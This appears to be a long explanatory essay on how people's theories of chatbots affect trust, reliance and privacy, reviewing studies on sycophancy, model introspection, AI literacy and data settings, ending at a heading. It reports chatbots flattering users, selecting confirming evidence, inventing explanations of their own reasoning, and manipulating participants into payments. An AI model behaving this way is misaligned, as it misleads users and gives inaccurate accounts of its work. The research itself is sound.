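How others describe chatbots can change how much of a mind someone sees in them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues tested this with three videos, each under five minutes. The videos had the same narrator, much the same introduction and ending, and a section on how models learn from text.

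The "machine" video explained next-word prediction with the example "My favorite summer activity is going to the..." The "tool" video listed uses and gave advice on writing clear requests. The "companion" video showed the model as a robot instead of a box and compared talking to it with talking to a close friend who cares about you. It ended by calling language models "social and intelligent beings".

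In November 2024, the researchers recruited 470 US adults who knew little about AI. Each person watched one of the videos or none, then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly capable). The researchers sorted the 40 capacities into three groups based on how the ratings correlated.

| Type of capacity | After the companion video | All other participants |
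|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, including intentions and beliefs | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the first two ratings by about half a point. Some of the increase could be people repeating what they had just heard, but the overall effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned. Even so, the emotional rating stayed near the bottom of the scale. Intentions and beliefs fell into the same group as emotions, so people who think a chatbot reasons well don't necessarily think it believes anything.

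Seeing more of a mind in the model didn't make people trust it more. People who watched the companion video rated their trust in its output at 4.31 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.77 among those who watched the tool video.

Nine months later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new people and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight hard factual questions with help from "Theta", an invented chatbot whose answers the researchers had prepared. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half also contradicted themselves, for instance by stating that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then adding that diving there is banned.

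The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, but none of the videos changed how often people gave the same answer as Theta, which was between 74 and 77 percent of the time in every group. People did notice contradictions, agreeing with Theta 85 percent of the time when its answer was consistent and 62 percent when it wasn't. The drop was larger, from 87 to 57 percent, among those who had watched the machine video.

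Explaining next-word prediction to people made them somewhat more alert to answers that contradicted themselves. It did not protect them against false answers that were internally consistent, and participants in general agreed with Theta at least as often when it was wrong as when it was right. The researchers deliberately chose questions that few people could answer, and they measured reliance within minutes of a single video. People who have heard for years that chatbots are friends, or that they are autocomplete, might behave differently.

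### Does talk of beliefs and goals predict what it does?

The three videos follow a distinction by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We can predict what a system will do from its physical workings, from what it is designed for, or by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. Dennett called the last the intentional stance, and people use it whenever they say a chatbot wants to please them.

The intentional stance, which treats a chatbot as if it had beliefs and desires, often predicts what it will do. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out that people can predict ChatGPT's reply by imagining what a helpful, honest and harmless assistant would say. Nobody could make the same prediction by working through billions of weights. The article also sets out an argument that chatbots may have something like beliefs and desires. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that explaining people by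 their beliefs and desires works so well because those states really exist, and the same reasoning might apply to chatbots if such explanations work for them too.

One reply is that the model is playing a part. Readers can predict what Sherlock Holmes will do next from his beliefs and goals, even though he never existed. Similarly, people who predict a chatbot's behavior well could be understanding the character the model has learned to produce, without knowing whether anything in the model shares that character's goals.

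Some of these explanations also predict better than others. "It wants to please me" correctly predicts that a chatbot will speak more favorably of pineapple on pizza when the user likes it. It fails on climate change, where most of the models in Timoneda's experiment hardly changed their answers, and for Grok, which argued with strongly liberal users about abortion. "It lied" predicts less well. A person concealing someone's birthday would know the real date and would probably stick to one false one, but DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts.

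### Does the model have beliefs or goals?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that a system with beliefs and desires needs both internal states that represent the world and stable tendencies to act on them. They think the evidence is strong for the first and inconclusive for the second.

Their main example of the first is Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. It learned to produce legal moves, and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them. To find out how it did this, the researchers trained a second program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 percent of the time.

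A probe might be reconstructing the board from information that the model never uses. Researchers can check this by editing the model's internal activity to represent a different position. If the model then produces moves that suit the new position, its representation of the board helps determine its moves. Goldstein and Levinstein take results of this kind as evidence against the objection that a model trained to predict text can't represent anything. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict the next move, and keeping track of the board helped it do this.

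But representing a black square is very different from wanting something. To judge whether a model has goals, Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether its output is stable enough that pursuing a goal best explains it. They find language models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. Timoneda's results are also mixed. A pizza preference that changes with the listener is hardly a preference, but a position on climate change that survives repeated pressure looks more like one.

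Zhan and colleagues are more definite. They define human-like deception as deliberately making someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false, to achieve some further aim, and they state that language models lack the mental capacities for it. They assume this, though, and their study of users wasn't designed to test it.

By that definition, an invented dissertation title isn't a lie, because the model has no true title to conceal. A harder case is a chatbot that gives a correct answer, is asked "Are you sure?" and switches to a wrong one. It may still represent the correct answer internally while it agrees with the user. Nobody can tell from the conversation whether it agrees in order to mislead or because training made agreement more likely.

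### Does it feel anything?

A system could have beliefs and goals, in the sense above, without having any conscious experience. Colombatto says most experts deny current AI could be conscious. But they have no agreed test for consciousness, and the leading scientific theories differ on what it requires.

According to global workspace theory, a thought becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, such as memory, planning and speech. A computer might be organised in the same way. In 2017 Stanislas Dehaene, the theory's leading advocate, and two colleagues argued that a few modifications could make a self-driving car conscious, as the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel recounts in *AI and Consciousness*. More recently, Gurnee and colleagues found something like a workspace in the middle layers of a language model, a part of its internal activity whose contents the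 model can report. Commenting on the finding, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see several close similarities to the human workspace but also stress important differences, including in anatomy and sense of self.

Other theories are less favourable. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical structure of a system, so ordinary computer chips would have almost none, no matter what software they ran. Some philosophers and biologists think that feeling depends on having a living body to keep alive. A chatbot's claims to have feelings are weak evidence, because a language model learns from an enormous amount of writing by people who describe their feelings, and it would produce convincing descriptions whether or not it had any. Its denials are weak evidence too, since developers can train a model to deny having feelings.

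Schwitzgebel concludes that nobody knows, including the experts, and that AI consciousness in the near future may be impossible but isn't obviously so. If he is right, people who give ChatGPT a 6 out of 100 because they aren't quite sure are not making a mistake, but someone who is certain that their chatbot loves them because it says so is making one.

### Asking a chatbot why

When a chatbot does something odd, many people ask it why. It nearly always gives a reason, in the first person and with no sign of doubt. But the explanation is also generated text, and nothing forces it to match the calculation that produced the earlier answer.

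*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, reports a mismatch of this kind. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it answers straight away, and found two processes running in parallel. One estimates the total at around 92. The other works out only the last digit, which must be 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

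The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It described the method taught in school: 6 plus 9 makes 15, carry the 1, then 3 plus 5 plus 1 makes 9. That method does give 95, but the researchers found no sign that Claude had used it. Claude learned to explain addition from people's written explanations. Its own method, which no text describes, developed separately as training adjusted its weights until its predictions were right.

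It would be odd to call this a lie, since people can't describe how they recognise a face either, and if pressed may just name a feature such as the nose. The tracing method works on a simplified copy of the model and misses part of what happens inside, so Claude's real procedure may be more complicated than two processes. Even so, this is a clear case of a model giving a fluent, sensible but wrong account of how it works.

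Later work found that models do have some access to their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey, also at Anthropic, recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as shouting. He then added that pattern to the model's activity and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time under the best conditions. It almost never reported an injected thought when Lindsey had added nothing. It reported noticing something before it had named the concept, so it can't have worked out the answer by reading its own reply.

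In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to Claude's internal activity before that point, Claude more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Claude was therefore checking something about its earlier internal state as well as the text, though this check was easy to fool.

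Both sets of results make sense if a model can report only some of what goes on inside it, as the finding by Gurnee and colleagues suggests. It may be able to report a concept that is currently active but not the steps it takes to do a sum. But an 80 percent failure rate under favourable conditions is far too high for anyone to rely on a chatbot's account of itself.

Chatbots cannot answer some questions by introspection. ChatGPT could not have traced its mentions of goblins to a reward signal this way, because training changes a model's weights without leaving a record of why. A chatbot can better answer questions about its context window, since it can read what is there, but it may still make things up to fill gaps, as Fable 5.1 may have done when Willison asked about its tool for ending abusive conversations.

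A user can often test a chatbot's explanation instead of asking for a better one. Suppose a chatbot recommends a hotel and says it chose it because the user is travelling with children. The user can make the same request in several new chats with memory off, mention the children in only half of them, and compare the recommendations. If the same hotel comes up just as often either way, the children probably weren't the reason.

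## Do mistaken theories lead to misplaced trust?

Pressing CLEAR too often did Norman's calculator users no harm. A wrong theory about a chatbot can do more harm, because people may use the theory to decide which answers to believe. A person has more reason to trust an exact date if they think the chatbot looks everything up than if they think it only strings likely words together.

Trust calibration is the match between how much people rely on a system and how reliable it is for the task. Over-reliance means following bad advice, and under-reliance means ignoring good advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that appropriate reliance means avoiding both. Someone who never listens to a chatbot avoids its mistakes but is badly calibrated, because they also ignore its good advice.

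People also sometimes rely on chatbots too little, though this gets less attention. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students answering quiz questions with ChatGPT, students ignored a correct suggestion and got the answer wrong in 14.6 percent of attempts, and followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer in about 4 percent. The researchers concluded that the students had not over-relied on ChatGPT, but the comparison depends on how often ChatGPT was right. If most of its suggestions were correct, students had more chances to reject good advice than to follow bad advice.

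### What is a chatbot's agreement worth?

Suppose, using invented figures, that a user thinks a claim has a 50 percent chance of being true and asks a chatbot about it. The user believes the chatbot agrees with 90 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones. In fact it agrees with 90 percent of true claims and 80 percent of false ones, because it tends to go along with whatever the user suggests. If the chatbot agrees with the claim, the user's mistaken theory leads them to trust that agreement too much.

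With even odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives

probability that the claim is true after the chatbot agrees = P(agrees if true) / (P(agrees if true) + P(agrees if false))

The user calculates 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82 percent. The correct calculation is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53 percent.

| What the chatbot does | What the user believes afterwards | What the user should believe |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees once | 82% | 53% |
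| Agrees three times, independently | 99% | 59% |
| Disagrees once | 11% | 33% |

The user reasons perfectly apart from the mistaken theory of the chatbot. Repetition makes the error worse, and even 59 percent is too high if the three answers aren't independent. If the chatbot would give the same reply every time, the user should stay at 53 percent.

The table also shows that a flattering chatbot's disagreement is better evidence than its agreement, because it rarely disagrees. The user still overreacts to the disagreement, lowering their estimate to 11 percent instead of 33.

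The opposite mistake is to think that a chatbot agrees with everything. A user who believed this would still be 50 percent confident in a claim after the chatbot agreed with it. If the chatbot agreed with only 20 percent of false claims, the user's confidence should have risen to 82 percent.

### Evidence chosen to fit a guess

A chatbot can also mislead people by choosing which evidence to show them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider a user who guesses how something works and asks a chatbot for examples. An unbiased source would take its examples from the world, but a sycophantic chatbot produces the examples you would expect if the guess were right. A user who doesn't know this will treat each example as new evidence for the guess.

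Let d₀ be what the user has already seen, h any possible explanation, and d₁ the chatbot's new example. If users choose their guesses in proportion to how likely they find them, then averaged over all guesses and examples,

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

A large group of such users therefore gets no closer to the truth on average, but each user becomes more confident in their initial guess. Being wrong about where the examples come from is enough to cause this, even in users who are neither lazy nor looking for flattery.

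Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 number puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule, or 2-8-14, which fits only the real rule.

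| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Took random sequences of even numbers from a list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Followed an instruction to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Followed an instruction to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Had no instruction about how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot, which had no special instruction, had about the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. A version told to praise the user enthusiastically did no worse than the default, with 11.8 percent of its users finding the rule. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the praise.

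The advantage of random sequences may be somewhat overstated, because more people in that group dropped out. The puzzle is also abstract, and a chatbot may reasonably take a stated guess as a request for an example that fits it. More importantly, the researchers varied what the chatbot did, not what people believed about it. The results fit the explanation that people misunderstood where the examples came from, but the study didn't test it directly.

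### Advice about quarrels

People also ask chatbots questions that have no hidden rule, such as who was in the wrong in an argument. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum. The forum's readers had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong. On average, the models responded to 51 percent of these posts by saying the writer was not at fault. *Science* published a version of the study in 2026.

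The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. After eight rounds, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves as more in the right than the other group did, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted their chatbot more and rated its answers as better.

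This experiment doesn't show how people would have judged their conflict without a chatbot, because everyone in it talked to one. Some of the difference may have come from the other chatbot making people more self-critical.

### Do people notice the flattery?

Higher trust in a sycophantic chatbot suggests that people don't trust it less for its flattery, but they may notice the flattery and like it. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether people notice. In the study, 24 undergraduates each worked on fixing two faulty machine learning programs, one with a chatbot that tended to confirm their misconceptions and the other with a chatbot that tended to correct them.

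Students achieved 49 percent of the possible improvement on average with the correcting chatbot. With the sycophantic one, they achieved 5 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from none. They rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. When interviewers asked whether the chatbots had differed, only seven of the 24 students described anything related to sycophancy. Another five mentioned differences such as tone or formatting, and 12 had noticed no difference.

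Some students blamed themselves. One thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions. This is another example of the mirror theory, and it was largely wrong, because students brought misconceptions to both chatbots at similar rates and the researchers had instructed the sycophantic one to agree.

The students weren't completely unaware, since they gave the correcting chatbot higher marks for suggesting alternatives. But one student believed a program couldn't be overfitting (learning its training examples too closely) because it used only six features. When the chatbot correctly said the program was overfitting, the student ignored the correction and rated the chatbot as unreliable.

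### When flattery doesn't win

The best evidence that people can cope with flattery comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and where the stock market would go. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

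The ordinary chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who decided alone. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent predicted that the chatbot would drive people further apart. The more sycophantic version reduced the convergence, but even it didn't leave people significantly further apart than those who had no chatbot.

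Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and discount it. In the earlier example, such a user would know that the chatbot agrees with 80 percent of false claims, so its agreement would raise their confidence only from 50 to 53 percent. People who used AI at least weekly converged more, which fits this explanation. But convergence could also occur if people believed the flattery and the chatbot's facts and counterarguments outweighed it.

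People can also converge without becoming well calibrated, since two people can move closer together and both be wrong. Some tasks, such as deciding how much to give a stranger, have no correct answer. On the tasks that did, talking to the ordinary chatbot made people somewhat more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations.

These results don't contradict the study of quarrels, because that study compared two chatbots rather than a chatbot with no chatbot. The subject probably matters too, since a chatbot can supply useful facts for an investment decision but has only one side's account of a quarrel.

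### Explanations and links

People also judge answers by how they look. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people each answered eight hard two-choice questions with help from an invented chatbot that was wrong half the time. The chatbot's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
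|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct. Links led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Agreement with wrong answers in the top row is high partly because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong unaided.

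Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked on a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but didn't open them. More careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The links in this experiment also led to relevant and generally accurate pages, whereas in real products the cited page often doesn't support the claim.

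Contradictions also helped people reject wrong answers. People agreed with 83 percent of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, but with 70 percent when it contradicted itself. A reader needs no theory of language models to notice, for example, that one answer claimed more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil but gave population figures that put the share at about half.

### Do people who know more judge better?

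Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found across seven studies that people who know less about AI are generally keener to use it. They measured interest in using AI, not whether people followed bad advice, so their findings don't show that ignorance causes over-reliance.

They also offer a different explanation, which is that people with less knowledge of AI were more likely to find it magical, especially when it performed tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as a sense of humour. They didn't rate AI as more capable. If anything, people with more knowledge did. In one experiment, the pattern reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, and people who knew more were keener on AI.

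Tully and colleagues measured how much people already knew and did not teach them anything, so other differences between the groups could explain some of the pattern. Conlon and Schwardmann's finding about weekly users has the same problem. Regular use may teach people to discount flattery, or people who are good at judging advice may get more out of chatbots and so use them more.

Experience may also improve people's judgement without improving their theories. Someone can learn that a chatbot's praise means little without knowing anything about reward models. In the study by Bo and colleagues, neither frequent chatbot use nor familiarity with the subject predicted who noticed the sycophancy, but it did less damage to frequent users' beliefs. In the Searchlight survey, regular users were no better than others at explaining how chatbots produce answers.

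### Teaching people how chatbots work

Researchers have to change what people believe and see whether their reliance changes to find out whether a better theory improves calibration. In the experiment with the machine, tool and companion videos, explaining next-word prediction made people more alert to contradictions but didn't reduce their overall agreement with the chatbot.

Acting out a model's training may work better than hearing about it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play a language model by predicting words, imitating example answers and choosing between replies to earn a reward. Afterwards, participants talked to a chatbot that tried to get them to donate to charity, hand over money for no good reason or book a particular hotel. All payments were simulated.

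Among the 274 participants, those who did the tutorial had 42 percent lower odds of giving in than those who watched a video on the history of AI. That would reduce a 50 percent rate of giving in to about 37 percent. The true reduction in odds could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 65 percent.

The tutorial raised people's scores on a questionnaire about their own AI literacy, but these scores didn't predict who resisted the chatbot. The tutorial also included examples of manipulation and showed how models use emotional appeals, which may have helped more than the lesson on training. Resistance isn't always an improvement, since the chatbot succeeded less often even when it was collecting for Save the Children.

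Practical teaching has had some success in schools. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a two-hour workshop for students aged 13 to 15 on how language models work and fail, and how to question them. In science tasks two days later, these students were less likely to accept vague prompts and asked more follow-up questions compared with a control group. This result is closer to well-calibrated trust than to a general drop in trust, but the workshop combined theory with practical advice, so either could have caused the change.

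Teaching can also help by changing what people type. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) reports preliminary results in which users who gave the chatbot poor initial answers got poorer advice back. Training users in AI literacy and prompting made the chatbot less likely to copy their mistakes, but didn't stop it completely.

### When "just autocomplete" backfires

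A lesson about how chatbots work can also make people reject good answers. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian high school students to read one of two texts. The longer one explained that ChatGPT is a statistical model trained to predict the next token, described its limitations and gave advice on using it. The shorter one gave only a general introduction. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong.

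| | Longer text | General introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong suggestion | 49% | 56% |
| Rejected a correct suggestion | 37% | 19% |

The small drop in over-reliance could easily be due to chance, but the rise in under-reliance was statistically significant. The students who read the longer text became more suspicious, but not clearly better at telling good answers from bad ones.

A theory that makes people doubt every answer does more harm as chatbots become more accurate. When half the chatbot's suggestions were wrong, students who read the longer text made the wrong choice about 43 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the others. If the chatbot had been right 90 percent of the time and the students had behaved the same way, the figures would have been 38 and 23 percent.

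The study had only 36 students, so the result is far from certain, and the text they read covered ChatGPT's weaknesses as well as next-word prediction. Puppart and Aru also cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of error. Short lessons don't always backfire, but a researcher who measures only whether people accept fewer wrong answers could miss the cases where a lesson does.

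The direction of the effect also depends on the belief. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on an AI writing tool when researchers presented it as having values. This is evidence that changing a belief can change reliance, but the belief that an AI has values is not a more technical theory of how it works.

### Warning people about flattery

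A simpler approach is to tell people that the chatbot flatters them. For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw no label, and some saw a banner that only identified the chatbot as AI. Others saw a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", either alone or with a statement that this can harm relationships and well-being.

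Telling people that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Both warnings about flattery made people trust it slightly less and see it as slightly less objective. But people who saw a warning were about as convinced that they had been in the right as people who saw no label, and they were no more willing to repair the relationship.

The title slightly overstates this. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be large enough to matter. The warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 or 0.09, but the margins of error extend to about 0.2, so the warnings could still have a small useful effect. Still, even when a warning clearly changes people's opinion of a chatbot, it may have little effect on what they take from the conversation.

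One reason may be that knowing a chatbot flatters doesn't tell people which of its statements are flattery. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations between a chatbot and a perfectly rational user. The user began undecided about a fact and updated their belief after each of 100 replies. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99 percent sure of something false.

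Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and estimated how much from its replies, went wrong far less often than users who assumed it was impartial. But when 10 to 50 percent of replies were sycophantic, they still went wrong more often than they would have with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates, the sycophancy became easier to detect. Informed users did worse with a chatbot that only selected convenient facts than with one that could also invent evidence, probably because selection is harder to spot.

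This can be consistent with Conlon and Schwardmann's argument that users who expect flattery can correct for it, because they looked at the average effect, while Chandra and colleagues counted rare disasters. People could discount flattery well enough on average while a few still ended up badly misled. The simulation can't show how many real people this happens to, but Chandra and colleagues mention two men whose chatbot conversations had drawn them into delusions. Both came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them but went on believing it for a time.

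## Do lay theories change how people protect themselves?

People who think a chatbot learns from every message may hide their names from it, and people who think it mirrors them may hide their opinions. Whether this protects them depends on whether their theory is right about the relevant part of the product. Some people also know about a precaution but never take it.

### Deleting chats and opting out

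Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a month. On average, they had taken 1.4 of the eight precautions on the researchers' list. Of the 211, 31 percent had deleted their chat history, 27 percent had removed sensitive details from a message, and only 7 percent (15 people) had opted out of having their chats used for training.

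The researchers also showed people mock settings screens and asked what each option would do. If they deleted all their chats, 88 percent expected the company to erase them permanently within days, although OpenAI may take up to 30 days, with exceptions. A more serious mistake, made by 43 percent, was to expect the model to lose within days whatever it had learned from those chats. The 47 percent who answered "never" were right, because deleting a chat doesn't change an already trained model.

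People were similarly confused about what opting out does. Fifty-four percent correctly said it would stop future training on their data but leave existing models unchanged. Another 36 percent thought it would also remove what a model had already learned from them, and 10 percent thought the company would keep training on their data regardless. Someone who believes opting out is retroactive can reasonably put it off until they have typed something they regret, but by then a model may already have been trained on it.

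The survey doesn't show that people delay for this reason. Malki and colleagues compared precautions by age, gender, education and patterns of use, but not by what people expected the settings to do. There are also simpler explanations for the low figure. Only 61 people knew they could opt out. Fifteen people did, so at least three quarters of those who knew did not. Many may not have wanted to, since 74 percent of the whole sample were at most slightly concerned about training. Others had given up, including one who wrote that avoiding the app wouldn't help because "you're still hoovered up as a data point".

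Awareness may be even lower than this survey suggests. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a larger UK survey, 54 percent of users didn't know that their data could help improve a model, and 77 percent weren't sure whether they could opt out. By contrast, 76 percent of the people Malki and colleagues surveyed said they had heard of companies training on chats. Their survey began with a definition of model training, which may be one reason for the gap.

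### Knowing about a precaution and taking it

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, found that 82 percent of 300 US ChatGPT users considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, while 47 percent had discussed health with ChatGPT and 35 percent had discussed their finances. The researchers call this a stark disconnect, but people may consider their chats sensitive because they have discussed an illness in them. Sharing sensitive information is also not necessarily careless, since people share it with doctors.

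A small trial gives clearer evidence that people don't always act on what they know. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) had ten computer science students use a copy of ChatGPT for tasks such as summarising emails and searching a lease. The documents contained invented personal details, and the students didn't know the study was about privacy.

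A second paper on the same students, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), reports that before the tasks, all ten said they could protect sensitive information by leaving it out. But in the first session, only one deliberately left anything out, and nobody looked for the privacy settings.

In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send a name, address, phone number or similar detail. It offered to replace the detail with a label, a fake value or something vaguer, and it linked to two privacy settings. Nine students tried to send such details. Three anonymised everything the panel flagged, five anonymised some of it, and one sent it all unchanged. Five students used at least one of the settings.

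The panel seems to have worked mainly by prompting students to think about privacy just before they sent a message, since they already knew the basic precaution. It also taught them to replace details instead of leaving them out. All ten mentioned this technique at least a week later, compared with three before the study. But the study had no control group, everyone used the panel in the second session, and the students had less reason to protect invented details than their own.

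The panel also had side effects. Four students noticed or suspected that it had missed other sensitive details, such as a bank account number, but did nothing about them. Another opted out of training, switched off memory and then stopped anonymising. He reasoned that the company had promised not to train on the data and would "lose a lot of money" if it did. He may be right about training, but opting out doesn't stop the company from storing the message.

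The same student didn't expect the chatbot to forget earlier messages in the conversation when he switched off its memory. He would have been right about the real ChatGPT, which still has the current conversation in its context window with memory off, but the researchers' copy had access to only the latest message.

### What a message gives away

One person in the UK survey wrote that chatbots can't threaten your privacy "as long as you keep anything personal to yourself". Withholding personal facts is not always enough, because a language model can infer them from details that seem harmless, just as a stranger might guess where someone lives from a remark about the local team.

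In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can anticipate what a language model could infer about a writer from a short comment. They showed 240 US adults comments written by a language model, each of which allowed a model to infer one fact about the writer, such as age, income or occupation. Participants correctly identified the fact as inferable 48 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for random answers. They did best on location and relationship status, at over 60 percent, and worst on occupation, at 21 percent. Participants who used chatbots more frequently did no better.

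The researchers then told participants which fact the comment revealed and asked them to rewrite it so that a model could no longer infer it. Only 28 percent of the rewrites worked. One comment began "MBA felt right" and mentioned doors opening in the writer's career. Replacing "MBA" with "Getting my degree" hid the writer's level of education, but deleting the reference to a career didn't.

In a sample of the rewrites, people most often paraphrased, which often changed the wording but kept the clue. Making the text more general or ambiguous worked more often. The sample deliberately included similar numbers of successes and failures, so its success rates can't be compared with the overall 28 percent. Rescriber, a tool designed to remove personal details, did no better than people, because it searches for explicit details such as names.

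Hiding facts in a real chat is probably harder in one respect, because nobody tells the user which fact to hide. But the researchers chose comments from which models could reliably infer something, and many real messages may reveal less. ChatGPT did better than people at the same task, and 50 percent of its rewrites worked. However, asking ChatGPT to disguise a message means sending the original to OpenAI, so this helps only if the user wants to hide something from whoever reads the text next.

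### Protection against flattery and mistakes

The Reddit users studied by Noshin and colleagues dealt with flattery by writing custom instructions that asked for criticism, wording their questions neutrally, pretending to be someone else or trying another chatbot. OpenAI also recommends custom instructions, while Anthropic's suggestions include neutral wording and starting a new conversation. Each method changes either the text the model receives or which model is used, but some of these changes are more useful than others.

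Good evidence supports neutral wording, because the models in Timoneda's experiment moved towards the user's opinion of pineapple on pizza once the prompt hinted at it. Users should leave out their opinion but keep the relevant facts, such as having felt ill after eating a banana.

A user who says that a rival wrote their essay no longer hints that they want praise, but the chatbot may then criticise the essay because the user seems to want criticism. For a quarrel, it is more useful to describe the same events in two separate chats, once from each person's side. If the chatbot supports the speaker both times, neither verdict is good evidence of who is right.

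Starting a new chat removes the earlier conversation from the context window. Tests by Jain and colleagues suggest that this reduces sycophancy in some models and makes little difference in others. But a stored profile can carry over into the new chat, and in some models it increases sycophancy more than earlier conversations do, so switching off memory may matter more. Even with no information about the user, some models are often sycophantic.

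Custom instructions work because the model reads them along with the question, but telling a chatbot to disagree doesn't ensure that its answers are right. A chatbot that has to find fault will criticize good plans too. In Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, a chatbot told to contradict people's guesses helped them less than random examples did.

Another chatbot's opinion is useful mainly when it disagrees. Take the earlier example of a chatbot that agrees with 90 percent of true claims and 80 percent of false ones. If two such chatbots made their mistakes independently and both agreed with a claim that had started at 50 percent, the probability that it was true would be

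0.9² / (0.9² + 0.8²) = 0.81 / 1.45, or 56 percent

A second chatbot's agreement raises the probability that the claim is true only from 53 to 56 percent. Real chatbots learn from much of the same text, so even 56 percent is probably too high. If neutral wording reduced agreement with false claims to 20 percent, a single chatbot's agreement would raise the probability to 82 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why rewording a leading question can help more than sending it to a second chatbot.

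Some Reddit users simply skip the compliments. This saves time, but the chatbot may still have chosen its facts and examples to suit them.

### Politeness, threats and tips

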